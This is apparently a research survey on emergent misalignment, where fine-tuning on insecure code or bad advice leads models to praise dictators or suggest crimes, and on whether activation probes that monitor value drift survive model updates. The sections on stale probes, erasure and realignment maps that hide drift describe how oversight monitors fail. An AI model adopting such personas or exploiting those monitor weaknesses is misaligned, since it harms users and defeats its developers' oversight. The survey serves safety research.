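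Gemma could likewise have represented both the truth about chakras and what its character would say, with the probe tracking only what the character would say. Opposite-day training guards against this confusion for only one simple instruction. A stronger test would train the probe on many characters with different false beliefs, then check whether the truth about the topic under discussion is still readable. Giving the model a practical task in the same conversation would also help, if the task depends on the disputed fact but does not call for the character's opinion.

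Fine-tuning can also teach a claim as part of a role. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose instructions said that certain facts were false but told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer held the false belief. By contrast, labelling the training documents as false did little to prevent belief, except in the egregious facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that even beliefs implanted with documents might be role-play or depend on context.

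Beliefs and roles may therefore differ in degree, depending on how many contexts a claim persists across. By that standard, plausible facts implanted with documents come closest to ordinary beliefs, the reversals in conversation look more like roles, and intensive character training falls in between. Emergent misalignment is harder to place because it arises from training on narrow harmful data that describes no character. Yet in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments it moved the truth probe by 0.28, more than character training did, though on different statements.

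## Why narrow fine-tuning can change a model's values broadly

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. Nadaf reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

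Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security course. The model fine-tuned on this version showed little of the broad effect, although it learned to write almost the same code. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the broad change.

### How reliably the effect appears

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every subject produced broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed in much the same way, so the effect isn't just a loss of safety training.

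The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the reasoning model o3-mini received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. Because a score carries much less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

Results from open models are less consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both seeds. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, but that advice is also more similar to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety.

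Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, separated eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.5. Across eight models, those trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 misaligned answers on the original eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. A model can therefore look unchanged on those questions even though its behaviour has shifted elsewhere.

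The effect may also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and almost eliminated its misalignment with 35 more training steps on secure code, or on correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly fast repair at first, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers corrected for length, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Quick recovery is therefore weak evidence about what changed inside a model, though the repairs by Wang and colleagues may not have had the same flaw.

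### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, then added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment. The feature that caused the most misalignment was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. Subtracting its direction made the fine-tuned models behave better.

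Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character, because that character makes such advice more likely. The character also has views on money, violence and politics, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning four open models strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models nearly to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

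In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. A model's "bad character" may therefore consist of several factors.

### Evidence about an author or a by-product of training

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of why the change spreads. In the *inference* account, bad training data act as evidence about who is writing. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the author is careful and a 1% probability that the author is reckless. A careful author answers an ordinary request with insecure code 5% of the time, and a reckless author 50%, so each insecure answer multiplies the odds of a reckless author by ten. Two insecure answers raise the odds from 1:99 to 100:99, a probability of just over 50%. If the request is for a security course, both authors would supply insecure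 code, so the answer gives no evidence about which one is writing. This would explain the result of the educational control.

In the *accumulation* account, a model's values change broadly as a by-product of optimisation. Suppose the recklessness of its financial advice is 3*s* + *f*, where *s* affects every topic and *f* affects only finance. Both start at zero, and training pushes the total to 1. Because *s* has three times the effect of *f*, gradient descent changes it three times as fast. Training stops at *s* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1. Recklessness on every other topic has risen to 0.9, although the training data contained nothing about those topics. The narrow solution, *s* = 0 and *f* = 1, fits the data just as well but requires a change about three times as large.

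Both accounts can involve something that different topics share before fine-tuning starts, but they differ over whether it represents the author. The educational control favours the inference account, but not decisively, because a model that already predicts insecure code in a security course has less to learn from it, so its weights may change less.

Nadaf addressed this objection by examining the first training step, scaled so that its size didn't depend on how much the model had to learn. The step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more than the step on the educational version did. However, the direction of a step on harmless conversations lined up with misalignment even more closely than that of the step on insecure code. Most of the movement therefore had nothing to do with the apparent intent behind the code.

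### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf's main experiments used the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to test whether a structure that exists before fine-tuning can control the broad effect. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, differences in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this with twelve pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four strongest directions of difference in each domain.

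The four domains' persona subspaces overlapped substantially, averaging 0.513 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains (0.801), so Nadaf checked whether the shared persona subspace merely captured style. Its overlap with the shared style subspace was only 0.182, so persona and style are largely separate in this model, though not perpendicular.

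Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations or added it to them. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, with a random subspace or vector as the control.

| Intervention | Persona | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% | not applicable |
| Subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model | up to 45.4% | no misalignment |

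The 45.4% rate is the highest reached while the original model's answers stayed coherent. Smaller additions produced lower rates, starting from zero. Part of the persona subspace lies along a direction associated with the model's normal assistant character. Misalignment was still 0.0% when Nadaf left that direction in place and removed only the rest of the subspace, which suggests that removing the subspace didn't work merely by disrupting that character.

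These are strong effects from a subspace that Nadaf fixed before any harmful fine-tuning. However, preventing broad misalignment also prevented the narrow behaviour, with the share of bad advice in the training domain falling from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf measured both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so anything that made all answers more benign would have lowered both. The subspace might carry misalignment in particular, or the ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still play a villain on request.

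The random control is also weak because random directions account for little of a model's activity. Nadaf matched the number of dimensions but not the amount of activity removed. Removing the style subspace would have been a fairer comparison.

All the results come from one model, in which the effect of insecure code was weak. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order. Several of Nadaf's other findings therefore rest on the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten good and bad answers, rather than on the answers it generates. The model had already gone through instruction training, so it's unclear whether the subspace comes from that or from pretraining.

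The subspace seems to matter more for forming the disposition than for expressing it. Removing it while the fine-tuned model was writing eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Preventing certain weights from changing along it during training had almost no effect (26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7% without the restriction). A change that depends on a few directions in the activations may therefore not depend on the same directions in the weights.

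Nadaf argues that the inference account explains the results better, partly because spreading the same amount of bad data over four domains seemed to strengthen the broad effect. But the formula 3*s* + *f* also predicts this. If each topic has its own *f*, training on four topics raises recklessness on other topics to 0.97, compared with 0.9 after training on one. The evidence for the strengthening is also mixed. Misaligned answers rose from an average of 15.4% with one domain to 26.9% with four, but the difference was not statistically significant.

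### Why the spread depends on the question

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the further a test question lay from the average training question in the original model's activations, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. We would not expect similarity to the training data to matter this much if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona. The researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each combination, which makes the relationship look tighter, but it appeared in many layers.

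Format also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, without changing its content, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. In one model, the misalignment directions produced by medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those produced by medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the medical model's direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%.

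Nadaf found that the persona subspaces for code and advice overlapped before fine-tuning. But the evidence that separately trained models change in the same direction comes from medical, financial and sports advice, which share a format, and this limits how far the findings generalise.

Li and colleagues also argue against the persona account on the grounds that models prompted to be evil show no consistent link between harmfulness and distance. The correlation averages close to zero, but it is −0.66 in one model and 0.69 in another. A shared persona could also be compatible with the distance effect if fine-tuning strengthens the persona most on questions that resemble the training data.

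Behaviour can spread to new settings even when the training data contains no evidence of a bad author. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, such as selecting farm animals by sex. The models then applied similar advice in settings where it was harmful, such as choosing job applicants. Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

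The proposed mechanism resembles how an edit to one fact spreads to others with similar keys. Fine-tuning similarly changes the model's responses to questions with similar activations, whether or not the same behaviour suits them all. When the researchers made the training questions' activations less similar to those of the test questions during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most settings, though the models fitted the training data somewhat less well.

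Bakman and colleagues present context confusion as a separate phenomenon from emergent misalignment. Misalignment on the original eight questions never exceeded 2%, and the directions for different kinds of harm were nearly perpendicular. The inference account would predict this, because good advice about farm animals is no evidence of a malicious author. Context confusion may help explain why emergent misalignment is stronger on questions close to the training data, but it does less to explain how training on insecure code leads a model to praise dictators.

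*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes in the original model and in the training data. The original model's activations on a question predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were after fine-tuning. But different training datasets produced different patterns across the questions, so the original model did not fully determine the outcome. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test questions in similar directions, and by one measure these shifts were more alike when the activations had overlapped more beforehand.

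### What a narrow solution costs

Ordinary training seems to favour the broad solution. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found general misalignment much easier to reach than the narrow kind, by measures of efficiency and stability. A summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that the broad solution fits the training data better and has more influence on the kind of text seen in pretraining. One possible reason, illustrated by the formula 3*s* + *f*, is that a shared setting with a strong effect needs only a small change.

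Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule to try to reach a narrower solution. No schedule gave much better behaviour on other topics at the same or lower training loss.

Stopping fine-tuning early sometimes prevents misalignment while preserving most of what the model learned about the task. In Schreiber and Goldstein's seven models that became misaligned after training on insecure code, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared had learned 93% of the task on average, but in two of them it had learned only 75% and 87%. For models trained on medical advice, early stopping never prevented misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant loss of alignment, so small changes may already have begun.

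In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a penalty to keep the change narrow. They identified 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both cause and repair misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. During fine-tuning, they penalised these features only for moving in the harmful direction, in proportion to the square of the movement. If a harmful feature rose from 1 to 1.5, the penalty was 0.25 times a chosen strength.

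At one setting, penalising these features cut broad misalignment by 93% on average across six domains. The narrow behaviour became only 4% less common than in training without the penalty, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The researchers had found the features using financial advice alone, but penalising them also worked in other domains. Penalising random features did not work. A mostly narrow solution therefore exists, at least for a while. This also suggests that preventing the broad behaviour in Nadaf's experiment did not require losing the narrow one.

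With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Restoring the original activations at the penalised layer eliminated it again, so the harmful signal was still present at that layer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then found new features there that could control misalignment, and penalising these as well kept the misalignment rate lower. The original 20 features may have covered only part of one persona subspace, or the network may have developed a second mechanism for the same behaviour, which would be closer to the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues describe.

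### Testing whether one factor is enough

A model's values can drift broadly even if it keeps its factors separate, so broad drift alone does not show that it mixes them. Suppose the model represents a speaker's character separately from the topic. Changing character from careful to reckless, like the colour swap in the toy network, changes only one factor but can alter answers on every topic. If the model instead stored character separately for each topic, fine-tuning it on bad financial advice could leave its medical advice intact. Broad drift is therefore easier to explain if all topics share one character factor.

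Entanglement could also produce broad drift, so the case for a shared factor needs more specific evidence. If a shared factor causes the drift, a few components should account for much of it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, using three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one's fine-tuned output moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's.

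| Bad advice about | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Answers did not become less coherent. Swapping the three shared heads' outputs between copies also preserved much or all of their effect on which prewritten answers the model preferred. These results support a small shared mechanism, but the experiment used only nine questions, and its three datasets come from the group that Li and colleagues found to be similar. Restoring the heads also left substantial misalignment in the medical copy.

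If only one factor changed, different bad behaviours should rise and fall together in a fixed pattern. Domingues and colleagues found that they only partly do. Across 104 combinations of model and dataset, the misalignment rate on the original eight questions explained about 60% of the variation in the eight behaviours. Among pairs of combinations with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Since Wang and colleagues also found features with different effects, several persona factors fit the evidence better than a single scale from good to evil.

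A change confined to persona factors should also leave unrelated abilities intact. Average scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions changed by less than two percentage points in six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested. But the share of coherent answers fell by at least 11 points in six of the eight, so fine-tuning often did some general damage. In Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, part of the apparent misalignment may reflect lost ability.

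It's harder to tell whether the change is local in representation, because interventions identify the directions that matter for a behaviour but don't show how much other directions changed. In the published models that Nadaf examined, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total change in the weights. Much of the rest may be ordinary learning about the training task, or changes that have little effect on the answers. To find out, researchers would have to compare the persona directions with control directions, after correcting for any rotation.

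## Monitoring value drift when representations move

Developers can look for value drift by testing a model's behaviour, or by training probes on its activations and tracking their scores. A behavioural test measures the same thing before and after an update, but it covers only the questions it includes. Probes can check every request with little compute, although they depend on directions that an update can move.

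### Tracing values through behaviour

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's stated positions change during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. They define a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on that topic. They asked 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify the stances. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

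Repeating the questions at many checkpoints gives two numbers for each stance. The *drift magnitude* is the change in the stance's probability over a phase of training. The *drift time* is the share of the phase that passes before that probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, set most of the stances, and did so early. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised neutrality by 0.01 and support by 0.15. Each model shifted toward the most common stance in its training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples are supportive,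 although both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions.

The next phase is usually preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues report that it caused little or no drift with two standard datasets, but their figures include some sizeable changes. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with one algorithm and 0.27 with another, more than Alpaca had changed support on immigration. They attribute the generally small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style and rarely in stance. When they built pairs with opposite stances, the DPO algorithm raised support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, left it unchanged.

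A developer who tests only the finished model would therefore not learn when its values changed, which is the best clue to which data changed them. A model's stated positions are also only part of its values. In the persuasion experiments by Geng and colleagues, models' actions kept changing after their stated beliefs had levelled off.

### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Much fine-tuning happens outside the company that built the model. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 publicly shared fine-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. They gave each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and had a judge model score the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The alignment shift in a category is the fine-tuned version's average score minus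 the original model's. The training tasks did not have to concern safety, though the researchers did not establish that all of them were harmless.

They count shifts smaller than 0.08 as no change. They don't list the sizes of the shifts, but we can estimate how often shifts occurred from one of their baselines, which always gives the most common label. If that label is "largely unchanged", as the baseline's scores suggest, held-out versions of Qwen3-14B shifted in about 35% of cases across the first nine categories, which include violence and cyberattacks. They shifted in about 52% of cases across the other four (financial harm, sexual content, copyright and politics). For Gemma, the figures were 46% and 49%.

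Some of this unevenness may be noise. The politics category has only 20 requests, so if two answers each score one point higher, the average rises by 0.1 and counts as a shift. Scoring the unchanged model twice would show how often that happens by chance.

Testing every version of a model is expensive, so Yoshida and colleagues also trained an add-on module that lets a fine-tuned model describe how its safety has changed. For unfamiliar models and categories, their best module correctly reported "safer", "riskier" or "unchanged" 56.3% of the time for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma. Always answering "unchanged" would have scored about 48% and 51%, so these self-reports can't yet replace tests.

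### How often fixed probes go stale

Probes take so little compute that they can run on every request, but most developers train them once and keep them fixed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how well such probes work after routine updates to two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training small matrices and adding them to the original weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

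Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Each of the study's 2,520 *cells* pairs one probe at one layer with one updated model. A fall in AUC of at least 0.05 counts as a large drop.

Large drops occurred in 1.9% of cells after quantisation, 43% after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA. About 14% of cells for fine-tuned models ended with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, but none for quantised models did. The results also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. The table covers all the updates together.

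| Probe for | Median AUC before | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The evidence is narrower than the number of cells makes it look, because the cells come from only 21 updated models, with 120 cells each (four kinds of probe, six layers and five training samples). Fourteen of these models are fine-tuned, but six differ from another six only in whether the LoRA matrices stay separate or are merged into the weights, so the fine-tuning results rest on eight main training runs. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is also uneven, because Duan used QLoRA only for safety training, while the LoRA figure is an average over safety, privacy and general instructions.

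In most cases, the information was still there but had moved. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cells where Duan tried this. Another repair, *realignment*, needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the original and updated models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In a further set of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard for repair was lenient, since a cell only had to regain half of its lost AUC or rise above 0.70, but recovery was often nearly complete. The probes for personal information, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations did not work.

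### Large rotations with little effect

Tsatsos reached a more reassuring conclusion about bigger updates. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was distilled, meaning fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples produced with a stronger reasoning model.

The *safety direction*, which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones, turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on prompts like those in the training data, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on an independent set.

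A turn of 35 degrees would usually do only modest harm to a fixed probe's performance. Suppose the scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with equal standard deviations, and their means are *d* standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, the separation for a fixed probe shrinks to *d* cos θ. In the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe reached an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation of 2.09. Multiplying by cos 35° gives 1.71, or a predicted AUC of 0.886, slightly below the 0.897 that the old probe scored.

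Distillation also rotated directions that had nothing to do with safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" and which of two arbitrary groups it belongs to, and these turned by similar amounts. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every model family. Someone who measured only the safety direction might have concluded that distillation had specifically disturbed the model's concept of harm.

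A probe's AUC can stay stable while its false-alarm rate changes, because AUC measures only how the probe ranks prompts. In the base models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 38% to 68% in the distilled models.

### Rotation, translation and erasure

A toy model that represents each request with two numbers shows why similar updates can have such different effects. The first number is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The second is 1 for long requests and −1 for short ones. A probe that flags a request when the first number is positive classifies all four kinds of request correctly.

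An update might rotate the activations, shift them all by the same amount (a translation), or erase the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. The fixed probe keeps its old rule. The realigned probe transforms the new activations with a map fitted to unlabelled pairs of old and new activations, then applies the old rule. The retrained probe learns a new rule from labelled examples.

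| Change | Fixed probe | Realigned probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 30° | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| Rotation by 90° | flags short requests | all correct | all correct |
| Shift of 3 along the harm direction | flags everything, but still ranks harmful requests highest | all correct | all correct |
| Harm erased | same score for every request | same score for every request | same score for every request |

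After an anticlockwise rotation by 30 degrees, the first number for a long harmful request is cos 30° − sin 30°, or 0.37, so the probe still flags the request. At 60 degrees the number is −0.37, and the probe misses the request. The probe starts making mistakes beyond 45 degrees, where length affects the score more than harm does.

This limit depends on how strongly the model represents each property. If harm ranged only from −0.1 to 0.1 while length ranged from −1 to 1, mistakes would begin at about 6 degrees. If harm rotated into a direction along which requests do not vary, even a 60-degree turn would only halve the scores. The angle therefore matters less than which other properties move onto the probe's direction.

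### Why the two studies differ

The size of the update does not explain why Duan found so many stale probes and Tsatsos found almost none. Distillation on 800,000 examples is a much larger update than a typical LoRA run, yet it left fewer probes stale.

Part of the difference comes from what the probes detect. Tsatsos's training prompts came from XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as asking how to kill a Python process. Duan used the same prompts for the refusal probes, which lost a median of only 0.005. Most of the large drops came from the probes for personal information and harmful requests. Duan suggests that a narrow property such as the presence of personal information may lie along directions with little variation, where a small rotation is enough to swamp it, as in the toy model. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models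 to handle personal information differently.

The choice of tokens may also matter. Duan's probes read only the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model replies, and fine-tuning on replies could change that position more than others. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, which would reduce the effect of a change at any single position. In a small check by Duan, probes on the model's response lost more than probes on the prompt (0.082 compared with 0.030).

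The choice of layer probably matters less. Tsatsos chose the layer that separated the training prompts best, while Duan used the same six layers throughout. But when Tsatsos tested a simpler probe at every layer, the largest loss was only 0.030.

None of this fully explains the results in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026). They trained probes on XSTest for two Qwen2.5 models, one of which Duan had also used, and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary probes lost between 0.048 and 0.098 AUC on average. The training recipe must also matter, so a developer can't assume that a probe will keep working because a similar one did elsewhere. Applying both ways of reading tokens to the same updated models would show how much each factor contributes.

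### Describing activations by their distances to examples

Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less dependent on fixed directions. They chose a few hundred example prompts, called *anchors*, and described each new activation by the angles between it and the anchors' activations. A probe trained on these angles can work on a different model, because the list of anchors stays the same when the number of dimensions changes.

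Rotating the whole space also rotates the anchors, so every angle stays the same. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart before and after any rotation. A translation changes the angles. Adding 3 to the first coordinate of each point gives (4, 0) and (3, 1), which are about 18 degrees apart.

After the refusal training, anchored probes that combined six layers lost between 0.001 and 0.042 AUC, less than the ordinary probes in every case. But the researchers kept the anchors' activations from the original model, so the new activations could rotate relative to them. When they recomputed the anchors with the updated model, the results were sometimes worse. On the larger model, anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary probes. The advantage may therefore come mostly from combining layers, which none of the ordinary probes in the comparison did.

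A probe can also fail to transfer to a model that encodes the relevant information, so a failed transfer is not evidence that the model lacks the concept. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.79.

### Probes on a model that is still training

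Probes decay most in models that are still learning quickly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small transformers on synthetic stories and fitted probes for details such as a character's name. Within 1,500 more training steps, the probes were performing almost at chance. By contrast, in an early test by Tsatsos, reinforcement learning barely changed the activations in all four base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. How often a probe needs checking depends on how far the activations move, so the number of training steps and the training method are poor guides.

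Realignment restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases Dingeto tried, including six where the probe came from a separately trained copy of the model. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Full recovery required a map that also stretched and mixed 16 to 64 directions. Undoing a single rotation, which is the correction needed in the toy world of shapes and colours, may therefore not be enough in practice.

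Dingeto also produced a real case of erasure. One training objective pulled the model's activations towards what a separate network could reconstruct from a text description of them. This removed details that probes had been able to read. Newly trained probes could not read them either, although the model predicted text as well as before.

A developer can also train the model to keep chosen information readable. Dingeto added small linear classifiers to Pythia-160M during training and penalised the model when the classifiers could not identify which of 64 common words had recently appeared. New probes then detected those words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the penalty. The penalty worsened ordinary prediction little or not at all. The gain covered only the chosen words, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps after the penalty stopped. Applying the penalty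 at every tenth step preserved much of the gain.

### Deciding what to check

These results suggest that the first check after an update should be whether the monitored direction has turned further than control directions at the same layer. One or two controls are not enough, because the prompt-length direction turned further than the safety direction in Tsatsos's models.

A measured angle doesn't show whether the probe still works, so the next step is to test it on labelled examples and reset its threshold. If accuracy has fallen, training a new probe helps show whether the information has moved or been lost. It has moved if the new probe succeeds where the old one fails. If both fail, the information may be lost, but it may also be in another layer or in a form that no linear probe can read. The new probe needs separate test examples and the random-label control that Barez and colleagues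 recommend.

A developer with hundreds of probes may not have time to recheck them all after an update. Duan trained a predictor to rank which to recheck first, using facts available before the updated model is tested, such as the kind of update and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, using this ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. The predictor barely improved on simple averages when ranking probes for a model that was not in its training data.

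Developers should most closely monitor the factors that many behaviours share, even when the probes for those factors look stable. A small change in a shared factor, such as the persona subspace Nadaf found, can alter answers on almost every topic, whereas a stale probe for personal information might miss leaks of that information. When a widely shared factor moves, developers should test behaviour on several unrelated topics. If a factor affects only one task, testing that task may be enough.

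Behavioural tests are necessary even when every probe works. An update could leave the activations for harmful requests unchanged but alter later layers so that the model complies where it used to refuse. A probe on an earlier layer would still identify those requests. Conversely, in Dingeto's experiments, changing the activations that held readable information barely affected the model's behaviour. Checks at each release also miss changes within a single conversation, where a direction can reverse while the weights stay the same.

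### What a realigned probe can hide

Realignment makes new activations resemble the old ones, which is useful only if the old reading is still correct. It was still correct in the studies by Duan and Tsatsos because their labels describe properties of the input, such as whether a request is harmful or a text contains an address, and updating the model can't change those properties.

Value drift is different because the correct probe reading can change. Suppose the first number in the toy model now represents the character the model adopts in its replies, from careful (−1) to reckless (1). Before fine-tuning, the model is careful on every ordinary request. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes it reckless on all of them, which shifts the first number by 2. A fixed probe detects this shift. But if a developer fits a realignment map to those same requests, the map subtracts the shift, so the realigned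 probe still reads −1 (careful) and misses the drift.

A developer can reduce this risk by fitting the map to fixed transcripts in which other speakers are known to be careful or reckless. Those speakers' character doesn't depend on the model, so a change in the probe's scores for them suggests that the representation has moved. The developer can then apply the map to the model's own replies. This works only if the model represents its own character the same way it represents other speakers' character, which would need testing. A simpler safeguard is to keep the original probe's score alongside the realigned one and investigate any large gap between them.

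A concept's meaning can also change for only some cases. Suppose a model stops treating requests about picking locks as harmful, so their activations move to the harmless side. A flexible map fitted to enough of these requests could move the activations back to the harmful side, and the probe would keep flagging the requests. That is acceptable for a filter on incoming requests, but the probe's output would no longer describe how the model represents them. A less flexible map would hide fewer such changes, but in Dingeto's experiments the simplest maps did not fully repair the probes.

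New concepts are even harder to detect this way. If an update adds a third number to the toy model, nothing in the old activations corresponds to it, so the map gives it no weight or uses it only to improve its estimates of the first two. Retraining the probe doesn't help either, because its labels still describe the old concept. A developer could instead fit a map in the opposite direction, from the old activations to the new ones, and examine what it can't predict. This remainder might contain a new concept, but it could also contain noise or information that the old model stored nonlinearly. The developer would still have to find out which inputs produce it and whether it affects what the model does.
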